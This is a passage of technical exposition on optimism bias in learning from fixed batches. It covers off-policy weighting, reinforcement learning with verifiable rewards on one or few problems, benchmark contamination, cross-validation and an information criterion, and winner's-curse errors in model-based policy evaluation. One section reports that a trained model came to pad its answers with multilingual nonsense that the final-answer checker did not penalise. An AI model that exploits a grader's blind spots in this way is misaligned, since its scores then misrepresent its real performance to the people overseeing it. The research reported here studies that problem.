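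No weighting scheme can supply information about actions that the old policy never took. Swaminathan and Joachims note that when such actions exist, one can construct problems in which the learner misses the best policy no matter how long the log is. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that bias can be substantial when there are so many actions that the old policy can cover only a small fraction of them.

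### Several passes over one batch of trajectories

Many methods for training policies alternate between collecting a batch of trajectories (records of states, actions and rewards) with the current policy and making several passes of optimisation over that batch. New trajectories can take a lot of resources to collect, and the extra passes get more improvement out of each one. But after the first update, the batch is a log from an old policy, so the learner needs importance weights.

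A case without any noise in the losses shows what can go wrong. Suppose a policy chooses action A or B with equal probability, and each always costs exactly 1. In ten episodes it happens to choose A six times and B four times. If p is the new policy's probability of choosing A, the weighted estimate of its loss is

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p).

The true loss is 1 for every p. The slope on this batch is 0.4, but the slope averages zero over all possible batches, so a single small step is harmless on average. If the learner keeps optimising on the same batch, it ends up always choosing B, with an estimated loss of 0.8. Practical methods subtract a baseline from the losses, which removes the error in this example. When the losses vary by chance, however, further passes over the batch still fit that random variation.

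Longer episodes add another difficulty, because a policy that changes its early actions reaches different states later. Correcting for this requires multiplying the weights of all the steps in the episode. If the new policy raises the probability of each logged action from 0.5 to 0.6, each weight is 1.2. The product is 6.2 over ten steps and about 83 million over a hundred.

*Proximal policy optimisation*, which was used for CoinRun and Procgen and is common for language models, weights each step separately and removes the incentive to move a weight far from 1. This keeps the variance manageable, but the states still come from the old policy, and the mismatch with the new policy tends to grow with each pass.

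Park (2026) argues in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* that the best batch size changes during training. Early on, the policy changes so quickly that the more precise gradient estimate from a large batch soon becomes outdated, so Park starts with small batches. To decide when to enlarge them, the algorithm measures how often the preferred action has changed across 2,048 recorded states. This improved results on Atari games, most of all with large networks. Park kept the number of passes fixed, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about how many passes are best. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of passes in the Procgen experiments and found no obvious gain.

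Even collecting new trajectories frequently does not enlarge a fixed set of environments. In the CoinRun experiments, the learner collected about 3,900 batches of 65,536 steps each and made three passes over each batch. When it trained on 100 levels, every batch came from those same levels, and the policy still failed a third of new levels.

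## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on few problems

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The language model is the policy, its weights are θ, an example x is a problem, and ℓ(θ, x) is the probability that the model answers x wrongly. Researchers usually report the success rate, 1 − ℓ, which training maximises.

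A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, the wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

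### Fixed problems and fresh answers

The set of problems is usually fixed, but the model writes new answers at every training step. As with the game levels, n is the number of distinct problems, and new answers add no information about problems outside the set.

Suppose a model solves half of all possible problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it answers 100 random problems once each, its measured success rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a thousand answers to each problem, the standard deviation is still 4 points, because the 100 problems may include too many easy ones.

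Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a bound with the same two sources of error. Let m be the number of answers per problem and C the number of bits that it takes to store the change in the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trained model satisfies

true success rate ≥ batch success rate − (1 + 1/√m) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2n)].

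More answers reduce only the 1/√m term. To make the bound useful, Zhu and colleagues greatly compress the change in the weights, in some cases to a single trainable number. The resulting guarantees for models with billions of parameters are within 6–11% of their measured accuracy.

The bound guarantees nothing for a single training problem. Even if the change in the weights fitted into one byte (C = 8), the deduction at 95% confidence would be at least 3 percentage points for 7,500 problems, 7 points for 1,209, and 259 points for one. If training on one problem works, the bound can't explain why, and the most plausible explanation is what the model could already do.

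### Two million answers to one problem

Training on one problem can improve a model about as much as training on more than a thousand. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a single geometry problem. Its success rate on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%, while training on two problems gave 74.8% and 36.6%.

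The researchers filled each training batch with 128 copies of a single problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. Over 2,000 steps, it answered that problem about two million times.

Another training problem gives the force of the wind on a sail and asks for the wind speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the problem. It answered 12.7 or 12.70 58% of the time, and 12.8 another 6% of the time.

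On both problems, training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but the test scores kept rising. The average over the six tests rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem, and by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem.

After about 1,400 steps with the wind problem and about 1,800 with the geometry problem, the model's answers to its training problem became garbled, with the correct calculation somewhere within long multilingual nonsense. The checker graded only the final answer, so the nonsense carried no penalty. Answers to test questions remained readable, and at step 1,860 the model trained on the wind problem solved 74% of MATH500.

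The batch score was close to 100% while the model failed about a quarter of MATH500, so it was useless as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems. Yet the model was about as good as one trained on 1,209 problems. Similarly, a linear regression can fit noisy data perfectly with little harm to its predictions. Wang and colleagues mention double descent as a possible parallel but do not test it.

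Training continues to have an effect after nearly all the answers are right because the training objective includes an entropy term, a small bonus for varied output, which causes an occasional mistake. A lone mistake in a group of eight gets a weight of −2.65, so the model still receives a strong signal. Without the entropy term, test scores hardly improved after step 150. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the single problem acts as a check on new ways of reasoning, because training discourages any that fail on it.

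### Output format and prior ability

The model can make much of the improvement without learning any mathematics. On MATH500, the untrained model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, so Wang and colleagues also trained it with a reward for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
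| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Entropy term only, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Readable answers, wind problem | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Readable answers, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| Correct answers, wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Correct answers, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

*Success rates in percent.*

With the wind problem, rewarding readable answers produces 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain in the average across six tests. The proportions are similar with the 1,209 problems. Rewarding correct answers adds 7 to 9 points on MATH500 in both cases.

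The missing boxes are only part of the explanation. When a second language model accepted correct answers anywhere in the text, the untrained model still scored only 35.8%. Up to about 40% of its MATH500 answers also ended in endless repetition, which can prevent it from reaching a result. A model that learns to finish its answers will solve more problems even if it learns no new mathematics.

A test that leaves the weights unchanged gives more direct evidence of prior ability. Wang and colleagues put the wind problem, with a solution the model had written, in front of each test question. This raised the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, while training on the problem raised it to 79.2%. The gain from the prompt alone was 87% as large as the gain from training. The smaller model reached 59.0% with the prompt, so training contributed more in its case.

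Little of the effect depends on an exactly correct reward, as tests with different answer keys show. The smaller model's best MATH500 score was 74.8% with the slightly wrong key of 12.8 and 73.4% with the more accurate 12.7. The score was still 64.4% when the key was a number the model never guessed, so it never earned a reward. It was 57.0% when the key was 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give.

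### Memorised test questions

Some of the gain may also come from *contamination*, where the test questions and answers were in the text the model was first trained on. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It builds on a finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improve on standard tests even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers.

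Yan and colleagues gave several models only the beginning of each test question and checked whether they could complete the question and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorisation, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

The researchers then studied how the models changed during training that rewarded wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned increasingly higher probabilities to the correct MATH500 answers, but lower probabilities to the full text of questions and answers. In Llama, both probabilities fell. The researchers could also raise or lower the trained Qwen model's performance on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons.

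On LiveMathBench, which served as an uncontaminated control, accuracy improved only marginally. Accuracy rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests better formatting or better use of existing skills.

These experiments show that models of this family can improve on MATH500 by recalling answers. They do not show how much recall contributed to the one-problem result, which came from a smaller model with a mostly valid reward. One of the six tests used for that result, the AIME 2025 competition, took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math. Training on the wind problem raised the score on this test from 4.6% to 7.1%, and training on 1,209 problems raised it to 8.3%. The test has 30 questions, so the wind problem added less than one correct answer on average, which is too small a gain to show how much recall contributed.

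Contamination affects both the runs with one problem and those with 1,209. But if both kinds of run mostly elicit answers the model has already memorised, their equal scores are weak evidence of how many problems a model needs to learn new mathematics.

### Choosing the problem and the checkpoint

The headline result came from a favourable choice of problem. Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training. They then tried training on some of the problems individually. They do not claim that training on one problem saves computation.

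The paper reports MATH500 scores for 14 problems selected from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. At each run's best point, the scores range from 45.0% to 74.4%, with a median of 67.1%. The two lowest scores come from a problem with a wrong answer key and one that was too hard for the model. The median is less than two points above the score from rewarding readable answers, so a typical problem adds little beyond better-formed answers, though the best problems add more.

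The choice of checkpoint (a saved state of the model) also raised the reported scores. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and chose the one with the best average on the same six tests whose scores they reported. A score near 74% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2 points. If 100 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 5 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run share most of their errors, so the actual bias is probably much smaller.

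Even the starting score is uncertain. The untrained model scored 36.0% as downloaded, but 39.6% after the training software saved it at a different numerical precision. Such variation cannot explain a gain of more than 30 points, but it does make small differences between the runs with one problem and with 1,209 meaningless.

### The same test on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models. The wind problem is the single training problem in every row.

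| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from 1 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | – | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 59% |
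| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | – | 38.2 | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 | 65% |

*Average success rate on six mathematics tests, in percent.*

Training on one problem nearly matches training on 1,209 only in the two Qwen2.5-Math models that had not been trained to follow instructions. In the other four models, it produces about 60% of the gain from 1,209, although the percentages in the last two rows are unreliable because the gains are small. Training on 16 problems comes close to the full result wherever the researchers tried it.

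Small sets can also make training less stable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B began to get worse after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16 problems. Llama got worse before step 200 in almost every configuration, so the size of the set alone does not explain its decline.

### Twenty passes over the same problems

A model can still be overtrained on a larger fixed set. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, with eight answers per problem in each pass. During the first five passes, success rates rose on both the training problems and the validation set, MATH500. After that, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while validation success stayed near 72%.

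The last fifteen passes therefore raised the batch score by 8 points without improving the model on new problems. They didn't make the model worse at single attempts either, so the optimism grew while the regret barely changed.

The picture is different if the model has many attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

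Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chen and colleagues found that on two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the average Pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between passes 5 and 20, but Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A model's Pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, can fall without any fall in its Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. A model that solves every problem half of the time has a Pass@1 of 50% and a Pass@256 of almost 100%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both. The training reward is the same for both models because it depends only on Pass@1.

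Chen and colleagues argue that most of the training is useless for Pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. If each attempt has a 1/8 chance of success, the probability that all 256 fail is about 1.4 in a quadrillion, so raising the success rate adds almost nothing. But further updates still concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours. By the end, 64.3% of the training went to problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight, up from 16.0% at the start.

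A model can get one answer in eight right even when p, its chance of answering the problem correctly on each attempt, is far below 1/8. If p = 0.001, at least one answer is correct in 0.8% of groups of eight, and Pass@256 is only 23%. The argument still holds for most problems with an observed success.

Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. They therefore disagree with researchers who take the decline in Pass@256 as evidence that this kind of training teaches a model nothing new. They also trained only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, so the updates could only make wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 on difficult tests then rose above the original model's level.

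The gap between training and validation success grew, as one would expect when a fixed batch is used repeatedly. The fall in Pass@256 is at least partly due to misspecification, because the reward ignores the variety of a model's solutions and would still ignore it if the model were trained on new problems. The experiment kept the number of problems constant, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

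### Higher rewards without better test results

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for the part of a model's learning that improves only its training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

Every ten steps, one version of the training replaced the accumulated change in each weight matrix with that change's strongest *rank-1 component*, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row. It then rescaled the component to the size of the original change. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards, but its test accuracy was only marginally better.

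Ye and colleagues conclude that the discarded part of the change mostly fits the training problems, and they call this *implicit reward overfitting*. The evidence is indirect, because they did not vary the number of problems and the comparison covers only one kind of puzzle.

The discarded part is also useful. Most finished models lost general abilities when the same simplification was applied to them once. One Qwen model's score fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on a safety test and from 74.3% to 71.2% on a test of general knowledge. The extra training reward came with changes that help to preserve other abilities.

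### More problems with the same amount of training

Measuring the effect of n alone requires varying the number of distinct problems while keeping the amount of training constant. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning from Less*, training Qwen3-4B on sets of 100, 200 and 500 problems. They trained a small set of about 100 million additional weights for 300 steps on counting and graph problems and for 1,000 steps on spatial problems. Programs generated all the problems, so the model is very unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand.

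Some sets contained only easy problems, while the mixed sets had equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. All the models were tested on questions of mixed difficulty.

| Training set | Counting | Graphs | Spatial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 29.4 | 26.1 |
| 100 easy | 21.9 | 33.3 | 49.9 |
| 200 easy | 40.0 | 32.9 | 56.7 |
| 500 easy | 44.2 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| 100 mixed | 44.2 | 29.1 | 56.6 |
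| 200 mixed | 43.4 | 32.7 | 54.3 |
| 500 mixed | 35.5 | 34.0 | 55.7 |

*Test accuracy of Qwen3-4B in percent.*

On counting problems, training on 100 mixed examples worked as well as training on 500 easy ones. Training on 100 easy examples left the model worse than before. Its validation reward peaked at 0.89 after 150 steps and fell to 0.59 by step 300, while some gradients were more than 850 times their usual size. This suggests unstable optimisation more than a perfect fit to the 100 problems. The runs with 200 easy problems and with 100 mixed problems remained stable.

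The fall from 43.4% to 35.5% with more mixed counting problems probably occurred because the larger set needed more training, so it does not show that additional data is harmful. With the number of steps fixed, the model trains on each of 500 problems a fifth as often as on each of 100, and validation rewards were still rising at the end. On graph problems, the model often reached the length limit on the harder ones before it could answer, so adding more of them gave little useful feedback.

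Most of the smaller differences are uncertain. Bauer and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the standard error is about 3.5 points on tests with 200 questions, though the graph test had 500. For the mixed counting sets, their text reports accuracies of 50.0%, 50.5% and 40.0%, which are higher than those in their table, but both sets of figures show a drop at 500 problems.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers a much wider range of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family. It reports that when mathematics problems are scarce, performance depends mainly on the total volume of training data and less on the number of distinct problems. According to Bauer and colleagues, up to 25 passes over the same problems gave results close to those from new problems. Like the one-problem study, this suggests that Qwen2.5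 models can reuse mathematics problems many times, but it provides little evidence about other model families or subjects.

*Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) describes a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos. Training it with GRPO on reused problems produced no reproducible improvement on held-out questions. The developers suspect that they lacked suitable problems. The model had already seen most of the relevant ones in earlier training, so higher rewards on those reflected memorisation. Only about 25 unseen videos remained.

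### Many problems of the same kind

A large set of problems can still have very little variety. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 problems generated from only 18 functions. Each function transforms a string of digits, and the model has to find two different inputs that produce a given output.

The model learned the task itself. Its accuracy was about 90% on six new functions of the same kind and stayed above 80% when it had to find three to six inputs. But accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose output differs in length from the input. The model worked backwards through the function in 85% of its answers to the familiar kind of problem. On the three hardest variants it did so less than half the time, and otherwise tried digits until it ran out of space.

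The model's success on new functions suggests that 18 were enough to represent their own kind. Millions more problems of that kind would still include no functions that change the length, so a larger n alone would not make the batch objective cover them. Pang and Wang instead changed the mix by adding an equal share of problems with exactly one solution, which reward working backwards more reliably. Accuracy on the familiar kind stayed about the same, but the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder variants and solved far more of them.

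## Measuring how much of a score is due to the batch

A solution θ̂ optimised on a batch has expected loss L(θ̂) on new examples. Its batch score L_n(θ̂) is lower on average, by an amount called the optimism. To estimate L(θ̂), the learner can either score the solution on examples that did not influence it, or estimate the optimism and add it to the batch score.

### Held-out examples

The simplest method is to set m of the n examples aside before optimising and average the solution's losses on them. This average is unbiased, and its standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the per-sample loss. The method needs only one optimisation, but that optimisation can use only n − m examples. Many learners therefore optimise again on all n examples after the test. The held-out score then describes a slightly worse solution than the one they use, so it slightly overstates the loss.

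A small held-out set also gives a noisy score. If the baker has 20 days on record and sets five aside, the held-out score has a standard deviation of 0.34, while the true loss is about 0.53.

### Cross-validation

*K-fold cross-validation* uses every example for both optimising and scoring. The learner divides the batch into K equal parts, optimises on all parts but one, scores the result on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The estimate is the average of the K scores. The method requires K extra optimisations, and none of the K solutions is θ̂.

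Each solution comes from only n(K − 1)/K examples, which is why the estimate is pessimistic. In a regular problem, the expected regret with n examples is B/n, where B = tr(H⁻¹J)/2. With fewer examples it rises to BK/((K − 1)n), so cross-validation overstates the expected loss of θ̂ by

BK/((K − 1)n) − B/n = B/((K − 1)n).

Iyengar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Five-fold cross-validation adds a quarter of the expected regret to the estimate, and ten-fold adds a ninth. The batch score has a much larger error, as it is too low by about twice the expected regret.

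*Leave-one-out* is the extreme case K = n. Each solution is then computed from all but one example, and the bias shrinks as 1/n² in a regular problem. But the learner must solve n extra optimisation problems, which may be impractical if each takes an hour.

### Optimizer's Information Criterion

The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* estimates the optimism directly from the batch. For a learner who minimises the batch objective without constraints, it is

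L_n(θ̂) + tr(Ĥ⁻¹Ĵ)/n,

where Ĥ is the average curvature of the per-sample losses at θ̂ and Ĵ is the average product of their gradients. The added term is the optimism formula for regular problems, with batch averages in place of the unknown expectations.

The criterion approximates leave-one-out. Removing an example moves θ̂ slightly away from the solution that suits it, which raises the loss on that example. Leave-one-out measures each rise by solving the problem again without the example, while the criterion estimates all the rises from the gradients and the curvature at θ̂. Iyengar and colleagues prove that the difference between the two estimates shrinks faster than 1/n.

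For the baker with 20 days on record, the average true loss of θ̂ is 0.525, and the average of each estimate can be calculated exactly.

| Method | Extra optimisations | Days behind each scored solution | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch score | 0 | 20 | 0.4750 | −0.0500 |
| Five days held out, then all 20 used | 1 | 15 | 0.5333 | +0.0083 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 16 | 0.5313 | +0.0063 |
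| Ten-fold cross-validation | 10 | 18 | 0.5278 | +0.0028 |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 19 | 0.5263 | +0.0013 |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 0 | 20 | 0.5225 | −0.0025 |

The criterion needs no extra optimisation, but the learner must know the formula for the loss, compute its gradients and invert Ĥ. Cross-validation only requires running the optimiser again.

Even with the bias removed, an estimate can still be far off on a particular batch. For the baker's original four days, the batch score was 0.1825 and the true loss 0.68. Leave-one-out gives 0.324 and the criterion gives 0.274, both still far too low. Those four days happened to vary less than usual, and no calculation using only their data can detect that. Iyengar and colleagues note that any estimate based on n examples has an expected squared error of at least order 1/n, so their correction does not improve on the batch score in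 that respect.

The correction matters more when a learner compares several solutions. A calm batch hardly affects their ranking, but the optimism is larger for more flexible solutions, so ranking by batch score is biased towards them.

### Choosing a portfolio

Iyengar and colleagues demonstrate this with a portfolio of 40 assets and 100 recorded returns for each. A single loss combines the investor's two aims, low risk and high returns. The investor minimises the worst average loss over all distributions close to the recorded one, instead of the ordinary batch objective. A number ρ sets how far those distributions may deviate from the recorded one, and ρ = 0 gives the ordinary batch solution.

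The true loss is lowest at ρ = 1. The batch score underestimated the true loss and selected ρ = 0, as it always will, because ρ = 0 gives the solution that scores best on that batch. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the true loss. The criterion stayed close to it and correctly selected ρ = 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly but took much more computation.

A smaller version with ten assets and 50 recorded returns shows the size of these errors. The ordinary batch score was too low by 0.091. On average over 200 data sets, five-fold cross-validation was too high by 0.025, ten-fold by 0.018 and the criterion by 0.005. The formula for regular problems predicts an error of only 0.011 for five-fold cross-validation. The excess may come from having just five examples per parameter, or from chance variation in the simulations.

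For the robust portfolios with ρ = 3, ten-fold cross-validation was slightly closer to the truth than the criterion (0.004 too low, compared with 0.006), but it took 6.6 seconds, while the criterion took less than 0.002 seconds.

In another experiment, the investor chose a limit on the weight of each of five assets. Over 200 trials, the investor found the best limit 6% of the time using the batch score, 65% using the criterion and 63% using ten-fold cross-validation.

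### Too few examples for the correction

The criterion becomes unreliable when there are many parameters relative to the number of examples, because the batch then estimates the true curvature poorly. Iyengar and colleagues predicted the quality ratings of wines from their chemical properties, using a loss that counts only large errors. They estimated the true loss from the wines left out of the batch.

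| Model | Parameters | Examples | Batch score | Criterion | Five-fold | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with ridge penalty | 13 | 650 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Quadratic | 92 | 650 | 24.2 | 41.0 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Quadratic | 92 | 1,950 | 28.2 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| Neural network | 185 | 1,950 | 27.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 37.1 |

*Average loss over 100 random choices of the batch, multiplied by 100.*

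With 92 parameters and 650 examples, the criterion corrected less than half of the error in the batch score. Its estimate was too low by about as much as the estimate from five-fold cross-validation was too high. A modified criterion that adjusts the influence of each example came closer, at 50.7. For the neural network, five-fold cross-validation took about 14 minutes and the criterion took about three.

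Cross-validation overestimates the loss here because holding out a fifth of the data changes the solution a lot. In the linear regression with 90 parameters and 100 examples, the expected loss on new data is 11. Leave-one-out trains on 99 examples and gives 12.25 on average. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90 examples, as many as there are parameters, so its expected estimate is infinite.

Leave-one-out can even reverse a decision. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example with 100 options, in which the learner may accept as many as it likes. Each accepted option earns 1 if it is one of 14 good ones and loses 1 if it is one of the other 86. The learner has three noisy measurements of each option, each with variance 2, and accepts every option whose average measurement is positive. Because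 this is a maximisation, the batch score is too high. It averages 18.36, while the true value of the accepted options averages 2.97.

Leave-one-out gives −1.86, which suggests that the learner should accept nothing. This estimate is accurate for a learner with only two measurements of each option, who accepts 16% of the bad options instead of 11%. Because there are so many bad options, that learner's true value falls to −1.87.

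The Optimizer's Information Criterion doesn't directly apply to this problem because the objective is linear and has no curvature. Gupta and colleagues instead estimate how the best attainable score changes when the data gets slightly noisier, and use this to correct the batch score. Their estimate averages 2.95. They designed the method for problems with many uncertain quantities and few measurements of each, where errors in individual corrections tend to average out.

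### When a model fills in the missing outcomes

A held-out set works if the learner can compute the loss of any solution on any example. The baker can do this because a recorded demand determines the cost of any number of loaves. But a log of past decisions contains only the outcomes of the decisions made under the old policy.

Importance weighting deals with this by using only the cases in which the old and new decisions agree, but the estimate can be very noisy. Many researchers therefore fit a model that predicts the outcome of every possible decision for every person. They choose the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, then report the average predicted outcome as the benefit of the new policy.

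Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this can fail even if researchers fit one model to choose the decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. The error in the evaluation is the second model's average error on the decisions that the new policy takes. Splitting the data makes the two models' random errors independent, but it does not help if both models make the same systematic error, because the policy then tends to take decisions that both overrate.

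A model of the wrong form can cause such an error. Suppose the quality of bread rises linearly with the oven setting, from 0 at setting 0 to 1 at setting 0.99, and then drops to 0 at setting 1 because the bread burns. A baker who has tried all settings equally often fits a straight line through the origin. The line has a mean squared error of only 0.003, but it puts the best setting at 1, with a predicted quality of 0.995, when the true quality there is 0. A second baker with separate records would fit nearly the same line and confirm the prediction.

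Bastani and colleagues' other example uses a model of the right form with a ridge penalty. Each person has a characteristic x, which averages zero, and goes to town A or town B. The outcome, where higher is better, is bx plus noise in both towns, so the choice of town makes no difference. In the log, nearly everyone went to B. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether x matters in both towns or only in B, and the penalty pushes the fit towards treating half of the effect as common to both towns and half as specific to B.

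This model predicts well for people in B, where the two halves add up to bx. For people in A it predicts bx/2. People with negative x therefore appear to do better in A, and a policy that sends them there has a predicted gain of about 0.2b, although the true gain is zero. The penalty has the same effect in every large sample, so a second model fitted to new data predicts about the same gain.

Both errors can occur even when the log is randomised. The models are accurate on average over the logged decisions, but the new policy concentrates on decisions that were rare in the log.

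A safer use of the model is to combine it with importance weighting. Let q(x, a) be the predicted loss of decision a for person x, and let w be the weight of a logged decision with recorded loss c. The *doubly robust* estimate is the average of

q(x, new decision) + w[c − q(x, logged decision)].

The second term corrects the model wherever the log contains a relevant outcome. If the old policy's probabilities are known and the learner chose the new policy without using these records, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is very bad. A better model makes the estimate less noisy. The model replaces the constant baseline β of the earlier estimates with one that varies with the person and the decision.

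### A survey and a simulation without real gains

Bastani and colleagues looked for evaluations based on fitted outcome models in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. A keyword search found 875 papers, which a language model narrowed to 111 using their titles and abstracts. After reading those in full, the researchers kept 55 that estimated a model, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used a model to evaluate the decision.

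In 35 of these 53 papers, the same fitted model both chose the decision and evaluated it. Four papers fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy to defend their results, which the oven example shows is not enough. The survey covers one journal and only papers whose abstracts claim an improvement, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. The survey also can't show how many of the reported improvements were wrong.

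To see how large the error could be in a realistic case, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to locations in the United States. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues had proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in every location and choosing the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Published estimates of the employment gain from such methods ranged from 22% to 75%.

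The simulation used the refugees' characteristics and the sizes of the 43 locations from the original study. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of one number that depended on the refugee and another that depended on the location, so no refugee was especially suited to any location. With every location filled to capacity, all assignments therefore had the same expected employment.

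The researchers fitted models to 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 new ones, repeating the assignment 250 times for each type of model. The original study's method predicted a gain of around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Two other types of model predicted smaller false gains.

Evaluating the assignments with models fitted to resampled training data did not reliably remove the false gain. The gain shrank but remained large for the original type of model, did not shrink for another, and mostly disappeared for the third. Resampled data overlap with the original data, so this is a weaker test than fitting a model to separate data. The evidence that a test on separate data can also fail comes from the two constructed examples.

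Importance weighting was unbiased in the simulation but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would happen to have gone where the new policy would send them.

Bastani and colleagues' simulation shows that this way of evaluating the original matching method would report a gain whether or not the method works. They stress that it does not show the method is ineffective. Before publishing, they sent their criticism to the researchers behind the matching studies. Bansak and colleagues responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which estimates the gains without an outcome model. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this work as an attempt to establish the gains rigorously. Evidence on whether the matching helps real refugees has to come from those estimates, since the simulation contains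 no information about how well particular people and places suit each other.

### Choosing among many candidates on one held-out set

If the learner scores many candidates on the same held-out set and keeps the best, the set becomes a fixed batch and the candidates are the possible solutions. The best score then makes its candidate look better than it is, for the same reason that the lowest batch loss makes its solution look better than it is.

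The damage grows slowly with the number of candidates. Suppose each loss is between 0 and 1 and the learner fixes k candidates before seeing any held-out score. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for each candidate, and adding up these chances limits it for all of them together. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on m held-out examples is within

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2m))

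of the true loss. The error is therefore of order √(ln k/m). With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

A second held-out set, used only once to score the winner, removes the bias. When no more examples are available, the best correction depends on what the learner wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for experiments that test several versions of something, such as a web page, on different people. It distinguishes optimism, the error relative to the chosen version's true value, from value bias, the error relative to the best version's true value.

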